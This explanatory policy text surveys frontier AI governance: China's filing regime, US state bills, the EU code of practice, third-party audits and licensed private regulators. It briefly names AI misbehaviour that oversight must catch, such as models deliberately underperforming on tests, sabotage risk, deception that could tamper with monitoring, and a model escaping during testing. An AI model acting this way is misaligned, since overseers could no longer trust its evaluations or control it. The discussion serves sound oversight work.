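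Governments could also phase in licensing. *Certified Safe* suggests that an initial version might require approval only for finished models and add permission for training later, when models become more attractive to thieves. Early requirements could be mostly principles, as Schuett and colleagues advise for frontier AI in general. Using principles would let licensing start sooner but give officials more discretion over whom to refuse.

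### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has reviewed generative AI services before they launch. Its rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies or laboratories use only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but officials can test the service and decline to accept the filing, so in practice it works much like approval.

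The provider submits its assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under a technical standard first issued in 2024, evaluators ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. These limits apply to errors in a model's answers, not to how often safe models are rejected or dangerous ones approved.

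The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, of which 238 were new that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies whose applications use a model already on file can follow a simpler local procedure.

These numbers show that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping an industry from growing. They are weaker evidence that it could detect catastrophic risks. Much of the Chinese review concerns political and social content, which evaluators can sample by asking questions. A model could pass and still be able to help an expert work on a pathogen. The system also lets officials keep a service from the public because of the opinions it might express, which is what opponents of licensing fear.

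### The release limits that California and New York dropped

California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Neither bill would have required a licence. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's Attorney General could have challenged their judgement in court.

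Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The first objection cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but does not limit which models developers can release.

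New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025 with the release limit still in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with language from SB 53, a change that removed the limit. In the earlier example, the original bill would have let the Attorney General argue in court that the model's help with a pathogen made its release unreasonable.

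## Writing the detailed rules together with industry

A law can forbid "unreasonable" risk or require an "adequate" safety framework, but somebody has to decide what those words mean for a particular model. California leaves most of these decisions to each developer. In the EU, independent experts wrote a common code of practice after long consultations with developers and others. Companies can use the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

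### From the AI Act to the code

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that fill in the details.

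Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed such codes in its version of the Act. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for these models and suggested mandatory self-regulation. Negotiators then added codes during closed talks on the final text. Companies would have to meet the duties but could choose whether to sign the code.

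The EU usually leaves technical detail to its standards bodies. Their work can take years, while the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025 (Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). Article 56 of the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August (text reproduced by activeMind.legal).

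The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and received 427 responses to a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The Office appointed 13 unpaid experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and *From Principles to Rules*. They wrote the text and, unlike a European standards committee, did not need consensus.

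They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies, civil society groups, academics and other experts could all join the working groups and comment in writing, but the chairs also held dedicated workshops for the companies that provide general-purpose models. Other participants met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions, where few people could speak, although anyone could ask the chairs for a separate meeting. The Act itself favours developers, since it invites them to "participate" in drawing up codes and lets everyone else "support the process". National regulators had no influence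 because none was operating in time.

### The safety chapter, step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Most of them form a cycle that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

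The developer begins by identifying systemic risks. It must consider a wide range, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and must assess four for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. It must also write scenarios, such as a gang with little expertise using the model to break into a hospital's network.

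The developer then analyses the risk, starting with evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks. Its testers need suitable access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must get at least as much out of the model as likely attackers could, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

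The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It might put the chance of a major attack on a hospital network at 2 to 5 per cent a year, with damage of €200 million to €500 million. The expected loss would be €4 million to €25 million a year (0.02 × 200 and 0.05 × 500). The code also accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, considers this step a major advance because companies had mostly compared test scores with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself (*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

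The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable using criteria already set out in its safety framework. For cyber offence, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, with at least one that the model has not reached. The lower tier might be exploiting publicly known flaws, and the higher one finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems. If the model falls just short of the higher tier, the developer must allow a safety margin for test errors and later improvements in the model.

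If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use the model, or offer its strongest cyber functions only to vetted customers. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, and the developer must repeat the assessment with them in place.

The model's weights also need protection, since a thief could remove the safeguards. At a minimum, the developer must plan for attacks by insiders and by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one.

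The developer then writes a model report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report includes the test results, any available reports from the outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more samples, which help them interpret low scores. A model may score poorly because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it refused the task, rather than because it lacks the ability. The report is normally due by release, though the Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

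Finally, the company has to make specific people responsible for risk. Under the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, an executive such as the head of research owns the risk, and another executive, who does not run research or products, monitors how the company manages it. Internal auditors check the process, and a board committee oversees it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that, of the measures in its commitment, this one most needed clarification, and supplied a detailed checklist.

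After release, the developer has to update its report if criminals find a reliable way round the safeguards. Under the code, it has five days to report a serious cyberattack involving the model. For its most capable models, it must normally send the Office an updated report at least every six months.

Under the code, as under California's SB 53, the developer chooses the tiers and could set the higher one at a level its models would never reach. But the code requires the tiers to be "appropriate", and the developer must justify them in a framework that the AI Office receives without redactions. This gives officials grounds to challenge a bad threshold, which California's law doesn't clearly do.

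### What signing changes in law

Signing the code is voluntary, and the benefits are smaller than some commentators have claimed. Both AI Frontiers and *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written before the third draft, refer to a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the code. This would require officials to start by assuming that these companies are obeying the law.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives this presumption only to companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company can use a code to demonstrate compliance, but under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the developer in the example followed every step and still missed an obvious danger, the Commission could find that it had broken the Act.

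| What the company relies on | What it must show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers |
| Code of practice | That it keeps the code's commitments | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission can weigh against other evidence |
| Neither | "Alternative adequate means of compliance" | The Commission assesses those means itself |

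In practice, signing may bring a company fairly close to a presumption of conformity. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign have to explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. The Commission also promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its powers to enforce the duties began on that date.

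The Act also does not make clear what counts as an "approved" code. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, can assess a code as adequate. Separately, the Commission can adopt a formal act that approves a code and gives it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission treats the assessment as enough for companies to rely on the code, and published the favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

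Nobody has settled what general validity would add. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* suggests that it could make the commitments binding on every provider, much as Germany can extend a collective wage agreement to employers that never signed it. On a narrower reading, the code would become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance. Either would greatly reduce a company's freedom to stay out. In September 2026, the Commission was still describing the code as voluntary.

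### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An earlier count had 26 companies.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow and Black Forest Labs; WRITER, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta |
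| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Zhipu, among others |

xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Companies in the last row must do the same for every duty that applies to them. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept the whole code, xAI accepts part of it, and Meta and Nvidia accept none.

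The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety chapter, because most signatories are small and may have no model with systemic risk. According to Prović, the drafters expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else, which raises the question of whether they used it to weaken the code. They also had a kind of veto, because the chairs knew that a voluntary code no leading developer would sign would be close to useless. But the Commission could have imposed its own rules if the process failed, which gave developers a reason to accept some burdens.

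The drafts contain some evidence of weakening. The second draft attached key performance indicators to its commitments, which could have given officials something definite to measure. The chairs removed these indicators from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said there that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text, but this proves little, because one commitment can contain many duties.

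Protection for whistleblowers shrank as well. Prović notes that earlier drafts had their own provisions, while the final text only refers to an EU directive that probably doesn't protect employees in the United States. This slightly overstates the loss, because the final text still mentions telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. But it lists these only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could argue that it had met the commitment in other ways.

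Other results are hard to reconcile with capture. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that industry wanted the code to stay within the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted compulsory outside assessment. The final text requires outside evaluators, with the two exceptions described above. Signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to their models after release, and may not retaliate against those who test the models responsibly and publish what they find.

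The summary of training data was left out of the code, although the Act had listed it among the subjects for one. Instead, the AI Office wrote the template itself and made it compulsory for all providers, which was stricter for companies that did not sign the code. According to AI Frontiers, 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. The duties took effect on schedule.

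Establishing who caused each change is much harder. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that they might later drop suggestions they had adopted, and that some passages were unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. A commitment that was dropped between drafts may therefore have been an experiment the chairs abandoned for their own reasons. The chairs also signed confidentiality agreements that prevent them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

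On this evidence, developers influenced the code considerably but did not control it. Leading members of the European Parliament complained of intense lobbying but considered the final text a compromise that kept the Act's core protections.

The best argument for giving developers access is that the chairs needed their knowledge. Someone who has never tested a frontier model for cyber risk would struggle to say how long a good test takes or which version of the model the testers need. A rule written without that knowledge might require something impossible, or something easy but useless. But developers also have an interest in shorter tests. The EU dealt with this conflict by letting companies supply information and objections while independent experts wrote the text. Future chairs could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing their reasons for each major change and naming the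 groups that asked for it.

Prović, an AI Office official and so not a neutral judge, also defends the process as more open than ordinary standard-setting, where participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. But Prović acknowledges that inviting a thousand participants can become a token gesture. The plenary sessions came close to that, because few people could speak.

### Principles and specific rules

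In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a legislature can choose between principles and rules separately for each safety practice, rather than once for a whole law. For each of nine practices, including model evaluations and the protection of weights, they consider how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. They would start mostly with principles.

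In the EU, the legislature wrote the principle that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk. The chairs turned it into a procedure, and each developer supplies the figures that matter most, such as its tiers for cyber capability.

The code is most specific about measures that engineers already agree work. For example, developers should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and check who has access to them at least every six months, though a company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The code is vaguest about how much risk is acceptable, a question on which experts disagree and the commercial stakes are highest.

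Papadatos would like regulators to eventually set explicit limits on risk, as they do in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can support such a figure with long records of how aircraft and their parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so such a limit would look more precise than the evidence justifies. A rule about measurable capabilities would be more practical. For instance, it could require particular safeguards once a model can break into a standard set of well-defended test systems without human help.

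While developers set their own limits, two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk was acceptable, and both claim to follow the code. The AI Office would have to compare their reasons and decide whether either company was wrong. If it explained these decisions publicly, other developers would learn where the limits were, and the principle would gradually become more like a rule.

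### Keeping the rules up to date

The code often requires measures that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice". A test for cyber risk that was good enough in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027, even if the text hasn't changed. This keeps the requirements current, but developers can't always tell in advance what officials will expect.

Under the Act, the AI Office must also encourage reviews of the code, particularly as new standards emerge. The Commission expects a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by about mid-2027. Prović wants a formal mechanism with a predictable timetable, so that technical provisions do not become obsolete. The EU's 2018 code on disinformation suggests that revision can improve a weak text. Critics faulted that code for its lack of enforcement, and a stronger version replaced it in 2022.

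Between reviews, the code's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret its existing text. Signatories discuss interpretation in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The taskforce should help companies apply the code consistently, but it may also give them another advantage over outsiders, because a narrow interpretation can weaken a duty as much as an amendment can. When the Commission publishes guidance, as it did in October 2026 on responsibility inside companies, outsiders can at least see and criticise the result.

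The EU has also used this method for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the code appeared in June 2026 and has since received a favourable assessment. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a change under which the Commission would write common rules only if it found such a code inadequate. This keeps the threat of Commission rules, which gives companies a reason to help write the codes.

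A harmonised standard could eventually replace the code on general-purpose models. Companies that met it would gain a presumption of conformity, which the code does not provide. But the Commission had not yet requested such a standard while participants were drafting the second code, and a standards committee would have to reach consensus on questions that the code's chairs could settle themselves. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* argues that a regularly updated code may work better than a standard that struggles to keep up.

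Developers also write shared practices among themselves, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as safety frameworks and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Its members can compare methods they would not make public, and they can agree on a better test without waiting for officials or a standards committee, but the Forum cannot fine a member that ignores what they agree on.

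The Forum's work could still acquire some legal weight through the code, which defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and reducing that risk. Five of the Forum's six early members have signed the code, so a method they all adopted would be a strong candidate for best practice. If they settled on a convenient but weak test for cyber attacks, the AI Office could object that it fell short of the state of the art, but the Office would need technical staff who knew of a better test.

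## Using independent auditors to check compliance

An independent auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's conduct or claims against stated criteria. It can read documents that a developer would never publish, and may have specialists that a state agency cannot hire. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The six companies in the White House accord promised to hire an auditor or evaluator by the end of 2026.

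Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information cannot replace independent auditing, because many details of a developer's safeguards should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing, since governments struggle to recruit and keep experts. They also think it unwise to give one institution all the power to oversee AI. But they want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate models and could gain work from the proposal.

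### Compliance, adequacy and the model itself

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and to put a filter on any model that gives "serious help". In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests before release, compared the results with its threshold, and switched on the filter if it was required. The auditor can check most of this from records and interviews, without knowing much biology.

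In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the framework is good enough. It might conclude that the threshold for "serious help" is too high or the tests too easy. To judge this, the auditor needs a standard from outside the company, such as a law, a code of practice or the methods of other developers. It also needs people who understand how someone might make a pathogen.

A model evaluation tests the model rather than its developer. Evaluators might ask novices to plan laboratory work with the model's help, once with its safety filter on and once with it off. From this, evaluators learn little about whether the developer follows its own procedures or has a more dangerous model that they never saw.

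An audit can address three separate questions: whether a developer followed its safety framework, whether that framework is adequate, and whether the model is safe. A developer can comply with a useless framework, ignore an excellent one, or skip every test it promised and still, by luck, release a harmless model. Customers who read that a company has been "independently audited" therefore need to know which of the three questions the auditor examined.

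So far, outsiders have mostly evaluated models. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and few had looked at how developers made safety decisions. They counted METR's examination of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first real audits, at the lowest level of assurance.

### An audit from scope to publication

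The auditor and the developer first agree on which models, activities and period the audit will cover. A developer may have a public chatbot, an internal research model with fewer restrictions, and special versions for large customers. An audit could correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled but miss the internal model. A company may also defend its public service well while leaving the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, even if a particular audit concentrates on one part of it.

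The auditor then needs criteria. In a compliance audit, most of them come from the developer's framework, so a vague framework weakens the audit.

Developers worry that auditors given access to their secrets will leak them or carry them to competitors. Companies already manage this risk during mergers by using a "clean team", which reads the other company's confidential information and stays out of business decisions that could exploit it. A frontier developer could also have auditors work in its offices or on monitored laptops.

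The auditor should choose for itself which releases to examine. It could compare the date of the biological test report with the release date, repeat some of the tests, and interview engineers as well as managers. It must also confirm that the tested system is the one customers use. A developer can loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool without changing the model itself, and either change could make the test results out of date. If the developer withholds information without good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

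The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the auditor's report but not to negotiate its conclusions. The auditor should word its findings carefully, because readers may confuse "we found no evidence of serious help in three weeks of testing" with the much stronger claim "the model does not give serious help". The report should also state which changes would invalidate its findings.

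Suppose the auditor finds that the filter was off for two weeks after an update. The remedy is to fix the filter, find out why nobody noticed, and have the auditor check again. An auditor cannot normally fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, so its report has to reach a board or an authority that can.

The board, and perhaps regulators, usually receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary. Desai, whose article on the accord appeared in *Fortune*, warns that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards for auditors. Her warning is still sound, and a summary that left out the audit's scope would be nearly useless.

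### Levels of access and assurance

With black-box access, an auditor can send questions to a model and read its answers, but cannot look inside. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of the model's training records or the probabilities it assigned to different words. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards, to see what a thief or a successful attacker could do with the model.

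Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions given its access, time and methods. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | One system has no glaring faults | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
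| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, unredacted safety documents, incident records, staff interviews | The company really ran the tests it reported and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
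| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and they suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance.

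The cost of the lower levels is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue. Finding enough qualified auditors will probably be harder.

The more important limitation is that audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch carelessness but depend on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A legislature that wants to expose developers that lie about their safeguards will need audits closer to level 3, or other sources of information such as whistleblowers.

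An annual audit is also not enough, because its findings go out of date as developers change their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring the parts that change fastest.

### What Illinois and California require

The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 starts on 1 January 2028. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, annual audits by independent third parties must examine a model's risks and the measures to reduce them. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the state's emergency agency or Attorney General on request.

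Accountants have generally accepted standards for auditing company finances, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalent standards for frontier models. A short level 1 audit might therefore satisfy the Illinois law. The law also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. This presumably refers to holdings such as shares, since the developer still pays the auditor's fee.

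California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state approve "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq's summary of the two laws, neither requires a developer to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone in California who sells or carries out a covered audit to register. The law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer followed the framework it published under SB 53 would probably count, but an evaluation of what a model can do might not. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit if another interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not staff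 an audit with anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the developer in the previous 12 months, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years.

Each report must describe the audit's limitations, any deficiencies and how to remedy them, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. Because this is mainly a compliance audit, a company with weak standards could get a good report unless the auditor decided to look further.

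SB 813's approved organisations form an optional higher tier. Auditors who apply must show that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods, and those approved must report each year on their methods and funding. A developer gains a modest benefit from such an audit. If someone sues over harm from one of its models, having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court could treat it as evidence of care and still find the developer liable.

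Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027.

| Measure | What is compulsory | What is optional | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an annual audit and publish a summary | Auditing more often or in more depth | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
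| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they do covered audits | Having an audit | Register by 1 December 2027; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Approved organisations must report annually | Applying for approval, or hiring an approved organisation | Criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| Order N-9-26 | The state agency must meet the earlier deadlines | The order places no duty on developers | Signed 18 September 2026 |

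The order also asked for advice on going further, and the agency published its recommendations in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report, the state would set baseline standards and licensed verification organisations would turn them into tests. The organisations would assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations don't bind developers unless the Legislature acts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names Gillian Hadfield, whose work on licensed private regulators appears below, as one of the four outside experts who advised on the agency's report.

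If California adopted the plan, verification would become compulsory, and auditors could use a public standard to judge a framework's adequacy as well as compliance with it. Virginia legislators have ordered a study of how to license auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California measures.

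### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, one of its major clients, and collapsed after Enron's fraud became public.

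An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can distort audits. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an environmental audit each year, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. The state already had rules on auditors' qualifications and limited how many factories each could audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

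Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for 2009 and 2010. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had independent technical staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

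Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

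The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. It does show that rules on qualifications and workload were not enough while factories still picked their auditors. Illinois's ban on financial interests and California's rules on objectivity may fall short in the same way. The drop in pollution probably also depended on the regulator, which could impose heavy penalties on the worst offenders once it had honest reports.

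California's November recommendations include part of the remedy used in Gujarat. CalMatters reports that they suggest the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting developers hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Under either approach, developers could pay a fee without choosing who receives it.

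Purely random assignment would work less well for AI, because few organisations can test a model for biological risk, whereas a technician can measure the smoke from any factory. There are also only a handful of developers, so each auditor might audit the same companies repeatedly. An authority could instead choose auditors at random from a short list of organisations with the right skills, and change each developer's auditor every few years.

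Repeat testing transfers more easily. Suppose an auditor falsifies 5 of the 50 results in its report and officials repeat 10 of the 50, chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false result is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 31 per cent,

so they would repeat at least one of them about 69 per cent of the time. The developer would have to keep the exact version that the auditor tested, along with its settings. Officials would also have to allow for ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently and many tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable anyway.

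### Boeing and the delegation of safety checks

Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that parts of the design met safety rules. The FAA had delegated work in this way for decades because it could not hire enough engineers to check everything itself, and flying became far safer over that period.

MCAS, the flight-control system in the two crashes, could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from up to 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not know about this increase, and some continued to rely on their understanding of the earlier version.

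A 2020 investigative report by a committee of the House of Representatives cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for the role.

Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case that delegating audits to the company creates a dangerous conflict of interest. A frontier developer's internal safety team is in a similar position to the Boeing employees. It can find problems that an outsider would miss, but its members depend on managers who want to release the model. An outside auditor should therefore test the team's work and be able to speak to its members privately.

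The change to MCAS is just as relevant, because a developer might also change an AI model after an audit. For example, an auditor might examine a model that can only answer questions, and the developer might then let it run programs on other computers before release. The audit report would accurately describe the earlier version but would be nearly useless for judging the released one. A law could require developers to tell the auditor about any material change, and could suspend the relevant findings until the auditor has looked again.

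### Private regulators licensed by the state

Auditors apply standards written by others, but in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting private organisations write the standards too. Governments would license these private regulators and set targets for the results they must achieve. Each AI company would have to choose and pay a licensed regulator, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete to meet the targets at the lowest cost, perhaps by inventing better ways of monitoring AI systems.

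A government might, for example, limit the rate of successful cyberattacks carried out with the models that a regulator oversees. One regulator might stay within the limit by requiring developers to check the identity of certain customers, and another by monitoring what customers do. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better, but it would need to measure the attacks and withdraw the licence of any regulator that exceeded the limit.

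Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own standards and audit its member developers once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

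If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not apply if the developer's own model escaped during testing and attacked the hospital. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone, and fears that a few unpredictable court rulings could set back American AI. Under his plan, victims would bear the losses and might have nobody else to sue. He accepts that a legislature could limit the protection, for instance to incidents with less than $500 million of damage. SB 813 gives developers much less protection, since it only makes an audit relevant in court.

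Companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. If companies A and B both joined a lenient regulator and a badly supervised model from B caused a disaster, A would lose its protection too. Company A therefore has a reason to avoid that regulator.

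This would deter some companies, but there are too few frontier developers for it to be a strong threat. If three of the largest chose the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct, so a regulator that was slightly too lenient with everyone would probably keep its licence.

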